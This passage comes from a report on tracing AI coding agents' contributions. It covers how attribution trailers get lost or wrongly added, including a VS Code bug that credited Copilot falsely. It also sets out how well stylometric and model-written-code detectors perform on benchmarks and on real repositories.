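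If the check works, ComfyUI's new commits will have almost no agent trailers from March 2026 onward, however much its contributors use agents. Researchers comparing the project before and after that month could mistake the effect of the new rule for a sharp drop in agent use. Contributors also remove the trailer before the merge, so the version that carried it never enters the project's main history, and a later reader would have no way of knowing whether the contributor had disclosed the agent's work.

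### Copilot's credit in Visual Studio Code

Visual Studio Code is Microsoft's code editor, and many developers commit from inside it. In March 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that version 1.110 could credit AI as a co-author of commits containing AI-generated code. Microsoft then changed the default repeatedly:

| Version | Default | Commits meant to get the line "Co-authored-by: Copilot" |
|---|---|---|
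| 1.110, announced 6 March | off | none, unless the user opts in |
| 1.117, 22 April | all | any with AI-generated code, including accepted completions |
| 1.118, 29 April | chat and agent | those with changes made through chat or an agent |
| 1.119 | off | none, unless the user opts in |

VS Code version 1.117 caused most of the problems, some of them by design. In the discussion thread *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, one developer reported getting the co-author line after autocomplete changed a single variable name, and another after accepting a typo fix in a changelog. AI had contributed to both commits, so the line was not exactly false, but it no longer showed that an agent wrote the commit, which is how a researcher would read it. Suppose that an agent wrote 60 of 1,000 commits and that developers accepted at least one completion in 300 of the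 others. The default in version 1.117 adds the line to all 360 of these commits, although the agent wrote only 17% of them. The narrower default in version 1.118 adds it only to the agent's 60.

A bug also credited Copilot on commits for which developers had not used it, even after they had turned off its chat features, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Dmitriy Vasyura, a reviewer on the Visual Studio Code project, acknowledged that the line crediting Copilot should not appear when a user has disabled AI features, or on changes that AI did not make. Some users deleted the line from the commit message, but it reappeared after publishing, according to heise online's *WTF*.

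Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026) announced the narrower default a week after 1.117 appeared, and heise online's editors found it in place when they tried that version on a Mac. Vasyura then promised to fix the errors and to turn the setting off by default in 1.119, which Microsoft did.

The update did not remove the false lines from existing commits. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request to correct one such commit in a software project of 3GPP, the body that sets standards for mobile networks. Correcting a message is awkward because it gives the commit a new identifier, and each commit stores the identifier of the one before it, so every later commit changes too. Many projects will probably leave the false lines in place.

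None of these reports estimates how many commits the bug affected, and researchers would have trouble filtering those commits out because the bug added the same trailer that credits Copilot's agent for work it did. A commit also does not record which version of the editor made it, and people install updates at different times, so excluding a few weeks of data would not be enough.

Some developers thought the threshold was absurd. One participant in the discussion thread pointed out that by the same logic, every tool that reformats code should list itself as an author. Others objected more to Microsoft changing the attribution in their commits without asking. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a user who had never wanted such lines, noted that the change was not immediately visible, and feared appearing to use an AI tool that their employer had not approved. A false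 marker can harm someone in that position, because an employer has little reason to doubt a line that the editor added automatically.

Vasyura argued in defence that some customers expect an editor to label AI-generated code and that many similar tools already do. Vaughan, discussing Codex, gives some better arguments for disclosure by default. A bank or hospital may have to show where it used AI, a team can require a second reviewer for agents' changes, and a developer tracing a fault can start from the commits that came from agent sessions. These uses all depend on the disclosure line being added automatically.

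The objections to the threshold and to the bug don't apply to a default that correctly credits only agents' work, which is roughly what version 1.118 was meant to do. The objection about consent still applies, although an editor could meet much of it by showing the line before the developer commits. By returning to "off", Microsoft stopped the false credits but also left most genuine agent work in the editor unmarked unless users opt in. The developers who opt in may differ from the rest, for instance because their employers require disclosure, so their commits may not reflect how everyone else uses Copilot.

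## Can an unmarked change be recognised from how it is described?

When an agent's commit has lost its marker, an investigator can still examine the change and its description. Coding agents describe their work in habitual ways. Claude Code tends to write a summary line followed by bullet points, and Copilot's agent opens nearly all its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Inferring authorship from such habits is called stylometry, and researchers have long used it to match code to human programmers. Three studies applied it to coding agents in 2026. The first suggested that agents are easy to recognise, but the results grew much weaker as the tests became more realistic.

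### Telling five agents apart

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, published in January, Taher Ghaleb trained a program to identify which of five agents wrote each of 33,580 pull requests from AIDev. The program used 41 features, including the length of the description, the share of commit messages longer than one line, how evenly a change is spread across files, and the number of conditional statements in the new code. It used XGBoost, a common method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it. The program achieved an F1 score of 97.2%.

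F1 combines precision and recall. The 97.2% is an average of the agents' F1 scores, weighted by each agent's number of pull requests. Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests, so the average mostly reflects its F1 of 0.99. Claude Code, with only 458 pull requests, had an F1 of 0.67. The program recognised 57% of those and attributed most of the rest to Devin. The macro F1, which counts all five agents equally, is about 0.89.

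The task was also much easier than the one a maintainer faces. Every pull request came from one of the five agents, so the program never had to distinguish an agent's work from a person's. Ghaleb split the pull requests at random, so the program could learn a project's conventions in training and then be tested on the same project. The text also still contained the agents' markers.

A marker can affect the result even if no feature is designed to detect it. Suppose Devin writes the one-line commit message "Fix date parsing". A blank line and a co-author trailer bring it to three lines, so a feature that counts multi-line messages counts the trailer as part of Devin's writing style. This feature had 44.7% of the total importance in the January study, more than any other.

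Ghaleb later measured the effect of removing the markers. The average share of multi-line commit messages fell from 55% to 2% for Copilot and from 84% to 28% for Devin.

In the January study, Ghaleb also wrongly concluded that Codex writes detailed commit messages, because multi-line messages were the most important feature for recognising it. An importance score shows how much a feature helps the program, but not whether an agent scores high or low on it. Codex is the briefest of the five agents, with a median commit message of 35 characters. The program recognised it by its lack of extra lines, and some of the extra lines in the other agents' messages were only trailers.

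### Removing the markers first

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reported these corrections in August, along with a new system that removes markers before it calculates anything. The system deletes trailers and "Generated with" lines, then links to the tools' websites and standard template text, and finally the tools' names wherever they appear in a sentence. The last step removes slightly too much, because it also deletes ordinary uses of those names, such as "cursor" in a change to a database.

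AgenTag can use four inputs from a pull request:

- its title and description
- its commit messages
- the lines of code it adds
- 41 behavioural features like those in the January study, computed from the cleaned text

Language models convert the text and code into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar passages. A small neural network then combines the inputs into a single list of 128 numbers, which works as the pull request's position on a map. Ghaleb trained this network with contrastive learning, which moves two pull requests closer together on the map if they come from the same agent and farther apart if they don't. Each agent's pull requests form a cluster, and AgenTag assigns a new pull request to the agent whose cluster centre is most similar to it.

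An ordinary classifier has to assign every pull request to an agent from its training data, but AgenTag can label a pull request as unknown if it is far from every centre on the map. To test this, Ghaleb held out each of the five agents in turn and trained the system on the other four. The average AUC for telling the held-out agent from the others was 0.84. With ten labelled pull requests from a new agent, AgenTag can add a centre for it without retraining, though the macro F1 across all five agents is then only 0.67.

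When all five agents were in the training data, weighted F1 was 0.96 and macro F1 was 0.84. Removing the markers therefore did little harm on average, but the effect varied by agent. The table gives each agent's F1 when AgenTag used only the pull request text and commit messages:

| Agent | Markers left in | Markers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Copilot | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 0.945 | 0.878 |
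| Cursor | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 0.717 | 0.446 |
| Weighted average | 0.973 | 0.947 |
| Macro average | 0.894 | 0.803 |

Claude Code's score falls furthest because AIDev finds its pull requests by searching for the co-author line. All 458 therefore contain that line, and a classifier given it can do well just by detecting it. The lower score of 0.446 is a better measure of how recognisable Claude Code's writing is, though it is noisy because the sample is small.

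Copilot remains easy to recognise without its name, but this may not last. It starts 97% of its pull requests with an "Initial plan" commit, which Ghaleb counts as a habit and does not remove. But the phrase is fixed, and GitHub could change it in any release. Ghaleb accepts that some of the strongest signs are probably specific to particular versions of the tools.

The wording of a pull request was much more informative than its code. In a sample capped at 2,500 pull requests per agent, the text and commit messages gave a weighted F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.59 for the code alone. Adding the code to all the other inputs made no real difference (0.907 with it, 0.909 without). Studies of human programmers, by contrast, usually find that coding style identifies the author best. Ghaleb argues that agents are optimised to write conventional code, so they differ mainly in how they communicate.

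### Agent or person?

A maintainer usually wants to know whether an agent was involved at all. Ghaleb also tested this, using samples that were half agent and half human. AIDev has no commit messages or code for its human pull requests, so Ghaleb collected them from GitHub. AgenTag separated the two groups with an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 using only the title and description.

Some of this performance might come from recognising the type of project. AIDev's human pull requests come from projects with more than 500 stars, while its agent pull requests come from projects with more than 100. When Ghaleb applied the 500-star limit to both, F1 fell to 0.86. The strictest test used only the 810 repositories with both kinds of pull request, and trained and tested on different repositories. The title and description then gave an F1 of 0.81.

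Because the samples were balanced, these scores overstate how well AgenTag would do in ordinary use. If AgenTag's errors fall evenly on both groups, an F1 of 0.89 means it catches 89% of agents' pull requests and wrongly flags 11% of people's. If agents wrote 6% of all pull requests, about 34% of the ones AgenTag flagged would be theirs.

### Agents' work labelled as human

Another problem is that nobody confirmed that people wrote the human half of these samples. Li and colleagues built AIDev's human group from pull requests in popular projects, excluding those their search rules had matched to one of the five agents. An agent's pull request that the rules missed, such as one from Claude Code that had only the tool footer, could end up in the human group.

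Ghaleb searched the 6,618 human pull requests for explicit signs of AI authorship and found them in 334, or 5.0%. This is a minimum, since the search could not find agents' work that had no marker. He excluded ordinary co-author and sign-off lines because people also use them. Including them would have roughly tripled the figure.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, cleaned the same group in a different way. They searched account names for "[bot]" and descriptions for mentions of AI tools, checked the matches by hand, and removed 1,044 pull requests (15.8%). The 15.8% includes ordinary bots, so it does not contradict the 5%.

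Ghaleb also ran a version of AgenTag on the human group to see which pull requests it found most agent-like. It could not see the markers, but it still gave high scores to many pull requests that had them:

| Score from the detector | Human-labelled pull requests | Share with an explicit AI marker |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6,618 | 5.0% |
| Above 0.5 | 693 | 18.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 87 | 39.1% |

This is good evidence that AgenTag detects something about how agents write. It also suggests that agents wrote some of the high-scoring pull requests that have no marker, but it doesn't show how many. Ghaleb read the 40 with the highest scores. Fourteen disclosed AI use, 16 had only the structured format that agents often use, which people can use too, and 10 were inconclusive. The detector was also trained on the same "human" labels it was checking, so Ghaleb treats its count of suspicious pull requests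 as an upper bound.

Besides turning some correct flags into apparent false alarms, wrong labels affect a detector's training, because they present some agents' writing as human.

### A test on ordinary commits

In October, Horikawa and colleagues published a much larger test with a realistic share of agent work. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories over three 15-month periods. The first period ended in June 2021, just before Copilot's first preview, and the second in December 2024, just before the first agent pull request in AIDev. The third, from June 2025 to August 2026, contains 169,761 commits with a marker from Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google's agent Jules. Claude Code made 83% of these. The study counts the other 2,654,096 commits, which have no recognised marker, as human.

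The researchers then masked the commits by deleting every line that contained an attribution, a generation notice, a link to a tool or a template, and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They also kept the test repositories out of the training data, because a detector might otherwise learn that a certain project uses Claude Code and flag commits because they resemble that project's.

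One of their detectors used XGBoost with 32 features of the message, the files and the code. Another used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a commit and the rarer it is in other commits. A simple statistical model then learns which words suggest an agent. The table shows how they did on 2,704,768 masked commits, of which agents wrote 5.9%:

| Detector and input | AUC | Precision | Recall |
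|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, message and code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| TF-IDF, message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| TF-IDF, code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |
| XGBoost, 32 features | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |

At the threshold the researchers had chosen on separate data, the most precise detector found about 80,000 agent commits and wrongly flagged about 160,000 human ones.

They also tried OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, without training it for the task. Given 16 labelled examples, it reached an AUC of 0.802, about the same as TF-IDF (0.799) and XGBoost (0.783) on that sample. Because a strong general model did no better with the same text, weak detectors are unlikely to be the only problem.

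### Mostly a matter of length

The detectors mostly detect that agents write long messages. In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code has 73 words, while the median human message has 10. Horikawa and colleagues built a detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed. Its AUC was 0.789, almost the same as the 0.792 that XGBoost reached with all 32 features. Without the message features, XGBoost's AUC fell to 0.645.

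TF-IDF and CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, both performed weakly when given only the code change. On the sample of 4,000, TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.621 and CodeBERT had 0.589. TF-IDF scored 0.716 in a different test, but the researchers ran CodeBERT only on the sample. Other researchers have built detectors specifically for code, but here adding the code to the message barely improved the results.

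To control for length, the researchers paired each agent commit with a human one from the same repository, programming language and month, and from the same broad ranges for words, lines and files. XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, which is close to guessing. TF-IDF did slightly better at 0.600. Copilot was easier to recognise, at 0.692 with XGBoost and 0.737 with TF-IDF.

Some of the drop for Claude Code could come from mislabelled commits. Agents may have written many of the unmarked commits with long messages, though nobody knows how many. If they did, matching by length would pair Claude Code's commits with other agents' work, and no detector could separate them.

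Leftover template text also made Copilot's changes easier to recognise in the matched pairs. When the researchers left in co-author trailers and Copilot's "Initial plan" lines, the AUC of TF-IDF for Copilot rose from 0.737 to 0.907. They regard these lines as leftover signatures, whereas Ghaleb counted "Initial plan" as behaviour. Either choice can be reasonable, since the phrase helps to find Copilot's work today, but a detector that depends on it may stop working when GitHub changes the phrase.

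Message length is just as easy to change. Ghaleb points out that a developer could use an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md to ask the agent for plain, human-like messages. The request would take one line, and few users would find the agent less useful for it.

### New agents and later months

New agents appear often, so a detector will have to classify commits from agents that weren't in its training data. Horikawa and colleagues tested this by leaving one agent out of the training data, along with every repository where it had commits. XGBoost then distinguished Claude Code's commits from human ones with an AUC of 0.702, and Copilot's with 0.706. TF-IDF reached only 0.630 for Copilot and 0.524 for Claude Code, so the words learned from other agents barely helped to recognise Claude Code.

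The threshold transferred even worse. With the threshold that suited the known agents, XGBoost found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, or about 700 out of 141,034. Cursor, Devin and Jules had AUCs of at least 0.89 when left out of training, but they had few commits. The detector may also have recognised them by their long messages, a trait it could learn from Claude Code.

These results don't necessarily contradict AgenTag's AUC of 0.84 for unseen agents, because the tests measured different things. AgenTag was tested on telling a new agent from four known ones, with no human work included. Horikawa and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell a new agent from people, which is what someone looking for undisclosed agent work needs to know.

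Performance also changes over time. The researchers trained XGBoost on commits from June 2025 and tested it on each later month without updating it. For Copilot, its AUC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. The share of Copilot's messages containing the "Initial plan" line also fell and then rose over roughly the same months. This may explain the dip, because the masking had left that line in, and it still affected what the detector measured, such as the number of lines in a message. Someone tracking Copilot's use with this detector could have mistaken the dip for a fall in use.

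Newer training data made Claude Code's commits easier to recognise. A TF-IDF classifier trained only on data from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.631 on those from August 2026, but training on data through July 2026 raised this to 0.801. Retraining requires recent commits with markers, so it isn't possible for an agent that never leaves them.

Human commits are changing too. Their median message length rose from 7 words in the earliest period to 8 and then 9. The overall increase is small, but messages grew longer in most repositories. Human commits also now change more lines per file. This makes detection harder. XGBoost distinguished agent commits from human commits with an AUC of 0.841 when the human commits came from 2023 and 2024, but 0.792 when they came from the agent period. People may be letting AI write their commit messages or copying the style they see around them, but unmarked agent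 commits in the human group would produce the same trend.

### How the agent share changes precision

A precision of 33% applies only when agents write about 6% of commits. To find what the same detector would do elsewhere, one first needs its false-positive rate, *f*, which follows from the agent share *s*, the recall *r* and the precision *p*:

*f* = *s* × *r* × (1 − *p*) / ((1 − *s*) × *p*) = 0.059 × 0.497 × 0.668 / (0.941 × 0.332) ≈ 0.063

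So the detector wrongly flags about 6.3% of human commits. In October, Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reported that agents start 40% of pull requests. If agents also wrote 40% of the commits in some project, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the precision there would be

0.4 × 0.497 / (0.4 × 0.497 + 0.6 × 0.063) ≈ 0.84

About five in six flagged commits would then come from agents, instead of one in three. The detector would be no better, and it would still miss half of the agents' commits. A team that uses agents heavily could reasonably trust a flag more than a team that rarely uses them, but it would learn less from one because it would already expect many of its commits to come from agents.

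The assumption that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same is a strong one. It did not hold for the detector that Horikawa and colleagues trained on data from June 2025 and never updated. As Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, the detector's precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8% to 32.0%. If both rates had stayed the same, the larger share would have raised precision to about 50%. The detector had therefore become worse at telling Claude Code from people, even though its precision had risen.

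This also limits the use of detectors for counting, because a researcher can correct a total for a detector's errors only if the error rates measured in one place and month hold in another.

### Is a ranking still useful?

A detector that is wrong about most of its flags can still help someone decide which commits to check first. When Horikawa and colleagues took the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 31.6% were by agents, compared with about 6% of all commits. This ranking is useful to a researcher who wants examples of agent work to check by hand, or to a maintainer who can inspect only a few changes closely. But the top 1% contains only 5.3% of all the agent commits, so a reviewer who stopped there would miss nearly all of them.

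A ranking is much less suitable for rejecting someone's work. If agents wrote 6% of a project's changes and the project rejected everything the best detector flagged, two thirds of the rejected changes would have been written by people.

Some maintainers already reject changes because they look AI-generated, without using a detector. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examines 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. In 117 of them, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the change looked AI-generated, and in 439 the maintainer gave no reason. Maintainers cited an explicit sign, such as a commit signed by an AI, in only 7.

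It is hard to say how often these maintainers were right. Contributors had disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of the pull requests, and only 4.1% of contributors protested. Few protests might mean that most of the judgements were correct. But pull requests closed without merging were open for a median of only about six hours, and a newcomer turned away that quickly may just leave. Raskin and colleagues had no independent record of who wrote the code, so nobody can tell whether a detector would make fewer mistakes than the maintainers did.

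Many of the other reasons maintainers cited were good reasons to reject a change whoever wrote it, such as failed builds, incorrect fixes and duplicates of existing pull requests. These are also easier to check than the style of a change.

### Masked commits and undisclosed ones

All these tests measure how well a detector finds commits whose markers researchers have removed. In practice, people want to find commits that never had a marker or whose developer removed it, and those may look different from the ones tested. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

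How different unmarked commits look from marked ones probably depends on why the marker is missing. If a developer only switched off the trailer, the agent still writes its usual long message, and a detector should do about as well as it did in the tests. If the developer commits the agent's edits by hand with the message "fix login", the detector loses its best clue, the agent's own message. Someone trying to hide the agent can also ask it for short messages or rewrite them. The results on masked commits therefore probably overstate how well a detector would catch the people a disclosure rule most needs to catch.

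The labels may also make the detectors look worse than they are. Horikawa and colleagues left Codex out of their list of agents because their rules could not identify its commits. Any unmarked Codex commits in those repositories therefore counted as human, and flagging one counted as a false alarm. But the detectors mostly treat long text as the sign of an agent, and Codex writes briefly, so they probably didn't flag many of these commits and would probably miss most of Codex's work.

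A better test would use unmarked commits that agents are known to have made, such as the 1,990 in the formal-proof repository. Running a detector on them would show how many it finds when the marker is really missing. This test could not measure the false-positive rate, because people made none of the commits in that repository. The result also might not apply to ordinary software, because the commits all come from one team working in an unusual language.

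## Can the code itself show that a model wrote it?

Detectors of agents' commits rely mostly on the agents' long commit messages. When a developer replaces such a message with a short one, an investigator has little evidence besides the code. Researchers could identify human programmers by their code well before language models wrote any, and detectors of model-written code now score up to 99% on the kind of code they were trained on. Their scores fall steeply on other kinds, which helps explain why Horikawa and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.716 when they tested real commits using the code alone.

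### Recognising human programmers

*De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015), the best-known study of human coding style, used C++ solutions from Google Code Jam, a yearly contest. Everyone in the contest solves the same problems, so a program can't rely much on what the code does to tell the programmers apart. In an ordinary project, one person may write the user interface and another the network code, and a program could tell them apart by that difference without learning anything about style.

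The researchers converted each file into a list of numerical features of three kinds. Lexical features count words, such as variable names and keywords. Layout features describe spacing, such as whether the programmer indents with tabs or spaces. Syntactic features come from the syntax tree, the nested structure of a program, in which a function may contain an "if" statement that contains a comparison. They measure how deeply each kind of element is nested and how often one kind appears directly inside another. Code from 250 programmers produced about 120,000 features. The researchers kept only those that helped predict the author and trained a random forest of 300 decision trees on them.

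The classifier learned from eight files by each programmer and then tried to identify who wrote a ninth. It was right 95% of the time with 250 programmers, compared with 0.4% for guessing, and 93% of the time with 1,600. In a group of 62 programmers, it was 97% accurate using only the code's syntactic structure and 88% accurate using only spacing and names.

These results depend on having a list of suspects and several hundred lines of code by each one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also point out that tests on contest code don't measure the effect of a project's style guide or of several people writing the same file, both of which are common in public repositories. *Git Blame Who?* (2017) later studied small, incomplete fragments, which are closer to what a commit contains.

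Detecting model-written code is a different problem because the detector has to separate everything that models write from everything written by millions of programmers with very different habits.

### Classifiers trained on labelled snippets

One approach is to train a classifier on snippets of known origin. GPTSniffer, from 2024, is an early example. According to *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025), GPTSniffer's developers took human-written functions from a public collection and had ChatGPT write a counterpart to each, which gave them about 7,400 samples in two languages. They then trained CodeBERT to tell the two groups apart. CodeBERT splits a snippet into tokens and converts them into a list of numbers, and a final layer uses those numbers to calculate the probability that a machine wrote the snippet. Training adjusts the whole model slightly after each error.

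GPTSniffer worked well on ChatGPT's code but poorly on code from other models, as *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) notes. When Orel and colleagues tested it on the broader collection in *Droid*, its weighted F1 averaged 52% across programming languages. The score rose to 97% when they retrained the same design on their own data. The original weakness therefore came mainly from the narrow training data, and much of the later work has gone into collecting more varied examples.

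### Measuring how predictable the code is

The other approach needs no labelled examples. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, so its output should look more predictable to a similar model than a person's writing does. A test can add up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a snippet *x*, each given the tokens before it:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

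A high total for a snippet's length suggests a machine, but simple code by a person can also be very predictable. DetectGPT, a test designed for ordinary prose, therefore compares the snippet with slightly altered copies of itself:

*D*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(*x*′) over the altered copies *x*′

Model-written text tends to be close to the most probable wording, so most alterations make it less probable and *D* is large. A person's text is less likely to be close to the most probable wording, so alterations may raise or lower its probability, and *D* is closer to zero.

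Both scores work less well on code because the rules of the language dictate many of its tokens. After "for (int i = 0; i <", a C programmer chooses the upper limit, and the rest of the line almost always follows the same pattern. Suppose that where there is a real choice, a model's tokens typically have a probability of 0.5 and a person's have 0.2. The gap in log probability is then about 0.92 per token. If the language dictates four tokens in five, and those tokens contain almost no evidence, the average gap falls to about 0.18, and a 100-token function is roughly as informative as 20 tokens of freely chosen text. Altering code causes another problem because replacing a token at random can break the program and make it improbable whoever wrote it.

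*Between Lines of Code* (2024) introduced DetectCodeGPT. To avoid breaking the program, it alters only the style of the code, mainly spaces and line breaks, which people often use inconsistently. In one example that DetectCodeGPT classified correctly, the programmer had put spaces around "*" and "+" but not around "/". DetectCodeGPT and every other method in the comparison failed on tidy human code in a standard style.

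Unlike trained detectors, probability tests can't overfit to training snippets. In *Droid*, a faster version of DetectGPT averaged 77% across languages without any training on code samples, better than every ready-made trained detector in the comparison. It was still far from reliable, and on a harder benchmark the following year it did no better than guessing.

### Familiar and unfamiliar code

*Droid* has 1.06 million samples in seven languages, with machine code from 43 models. The samples cover general software from GitHub, solutions to contest problems, and code from research and data science. Orel and colleagues trained one detector on all of this and others on a single type of code. The table shows their weighted F1 scores, in per cent, for telling human from machine code:

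| Trained on | Tested on general code | Tested on contest code | Tested on research code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code | 99.3 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| Contest code | 49.6 | 98.3 | 60.8 |
| Research code | 47.0 | 48.0 | 72.6 |
| All three | 99.2 | 98.2 | 87.6 |

A detector trained on contest solutions was almost perfect on new contest solutions but scored only about 50% on the kind of code found in public repositories. Changing the programming language lowered scores less. A detector trained only on Java scored 96% on C#, which has a similar syntax, and 76% on Python.

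A larger benchmark tested both changes together. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) has about two million samples in nine languages, from 77 models. For its main test, detectors trained on contest code in Python, Java and C++. The scores below are macro F1, averaged over all the detectors:

| Test code | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar type, familiar languages | 0.63 |
| Familiar type, new languages | 0.42 |
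| New type, familiar languages | 0.20 |
| New type, new languages | 0.21 |

The averages include some weak detectors, but none of the trained detectors beat random guessing, which scores 0.457 on the full test set. Labelling every sample as human would score 0.438, which implies that machines wrote about 22% of the samples. Labelling every sample as machine-written would then score 0.180. Six of the nine simpler detectors scored exactly that, so they probably labelled every sample as machine-written. All six used features from the syntax tree, the kind of feature that worked best for identifying human programmers.

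Orel and colleagues found a similar pattern in the individual errors. Every detector wrongly flagged certain human samples, but at least one detector caught each machine sample. The wrongly flagged samples were unlike the human code in the training data, though they had none of the usual signs of model-written code, such as wordy comments or repetitive structure. Detectors of this kind are therefore especially risky for programmers with unusual habits, or in any field that the training data left out.

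Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model with no training for the task, got the best score on this test. It reached 0.62 on a 5% sample when told to reason step by step.

### A competition on the same problem

In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, ran a task on machine-generated code. One part tested whether a system trained on contest code could recognise model-written code in GitHub repositories. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports that this part had 500,000 training samples, about 457,000 of them in Python, and 500,000 test samples that included five new languages as well as research and production code.

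The entries did better than the detectors in *AICD Bench*, but they still lost much of their accuracy on new code. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, came sixth of 81 teams with a macro F1 of 0.737. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) compares three language models before and after training on the task:

| Model | Familiar code, before | Familiar code, after | New code, before | New code, after |
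|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.523 | 0.991 | 0.436 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.530 | 0.994 | 0.508 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.359 | 0.996 | 0.449 | 0.789 |

After training, the three models perform almost identically on familiar code. On new code, training helped the largest model a great deal but barely helped the smallest. A developer who tested only on familiar code would therefore have no reason to choose the 72-billion-parameter model over one with 8 billion.

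Smaller models could fail completely. In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026) trained CodeBERT to an F1 of 0.99, which fell to 0.35 on new languages and types of code. There it caught 88% of the machine-written samples, but only 22% of the samples it flagged were machine-written. Machines also wrote 22% of the test set in the similarly designed *AICD Bench*. If the share was the same in this test set, flagging samples at random would have been just as precise.

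### New models

Detectors seem to lose less performance on code from new models than on new types of code, at least when they only have to tell whether a machine was involved. Orel and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, CodeMirage, on which the best trained detectors kept an F1 above 80% for models missing from their training data.

Identifying which model wrote the code is much harder. *AICD Bench* tests whether detectors can assign code to one of 11 model families or to a human. Detectors averaged a macro F1 of 0.15 on code from models in the training data and 0.05 on code from new models in the same families. The best detector recognised 81% of the code from OpenAI's models, but that family contained only two closely related models. It labelled as human 48% of the code from StarCoder, a family trained mostly on open-source code. In the competition's version of this task, Ispas and Nisioi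 came seventh of 34 teams with a score of 0.42.

None of the 11 families is Anthropic's. *Droid* also leaves out Anthropic's models, partly because of the cost of generating code with them. The benchmarks therefore don't show how well a detector would recognise code from Claude Code, which made most of the agent commits in the test by Horikawa and colleagues.

### Mixed, edited and disguised code

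To create the mixed samples for *Droid*, Orel and colleagues had a model finish a person's program, fill a gap in it, or rewrite it. Adding mixed code as a third category, alongside human-written and AI-written code, lowered their larger detector's average score across categories from 97% to 89%.

Detection was worse for the mixed category in *AICD Bench*, where the best detector identified 39% of the mixed samples and labelled 58% as fully machine-written. In the competition, *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.686 for separating human, machine, mixed and disguised code. Mixed code had the lowest score there too, and the system most often confused it with machine code. Some of this confusion is reasonable, because a model that rewrites an entire program has written all of its text, even if a person designed it.

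In public repositories, an agent often writes a draft and a person then revises it. None of the three methods in *Droid* produces mixed code this way, so its scores for mixed code may not apply to the most common kind.

Detectors do even worse when code is deliberately disguised. Orel and colleagues tested code that models had produced to look human. Two classifiers that scored 97% and 99% on ordinary samples detected only 55% and 51% of the disguised ones, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, detected 10%. A detector trained on examples of disguised code detected 92%, but those examples came from the same collection as the test, so it might do worse on a kind of disguise it had not seen.

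### Differences that persist in real repositories

Benchmark samples are usually a model's answer to a single prompt. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, instead studied code that developers had accepted into their projects. They searched GitHub for files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They used rules to discard comments that credited a tool with something other than code, such as text or data, and had a language model classify the unclear cases. In manual checks on an earlier version of the dataset, 88 of 100 samples that the rules had accepted as AI code were classified correctly, as were 85 of 100 that the language model had accepted. They then paired the AI code with code of similar size that humans had written in the same repository and language before AI tools were available.

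Across 77 measures, such as function length and nesting depth, most differences were tiny. Mao and colleagues report them as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within each group. The most notable difference in class design, the depth of inheritance in C++, had a *d* of 0.22. If that measure followed a bell curve in both groups, a detector using it alone would have an AUC of about 0.56. The researchers' suggested explanation is that developers revise a model's code until it fits the project, which would remove many of the differences seen in laboratory samples.

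Two differences did persist. AI code had a larger share of comments, and it duplicated less code from other files (13%, compared with 27% for human code). The difference in comments may result partly from the labelling method, because every AI sample came from a file with a comment that mentioned a tool, and developers who write such comments may write more comments in general. The difference in duplication doesn't have this problem, but measuring it requires the rest of the repository, which a snippet detector doesn't have.

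The sample may also represent code pasted from chatbots better than code written by agents. ChatGPT and other general-purpose models dominated an earlier version of the dataset. The commits that introduced the AI code were also smaller than the human commits used for comparison. In data that Horikawa and colleagues collected, Claude Code's commits were larger than human ones, with a median of 60 changed lines against 21.

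Those data cover agents, and they also show only small differences in the code. Horikawa and colleagues found that the clearest difference for Claude Code was the number of distinct tokens a commit adds. In a typical repository, a random Claude Code commit has about a 63% chance of adding more distinct tokens than a random human commit, but this mostly reflects commit size. When they compared commits of similar size, the code alone distinguished Claude Code commits from human ones with an AUC of 0.533.

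### From a snippet to a commit

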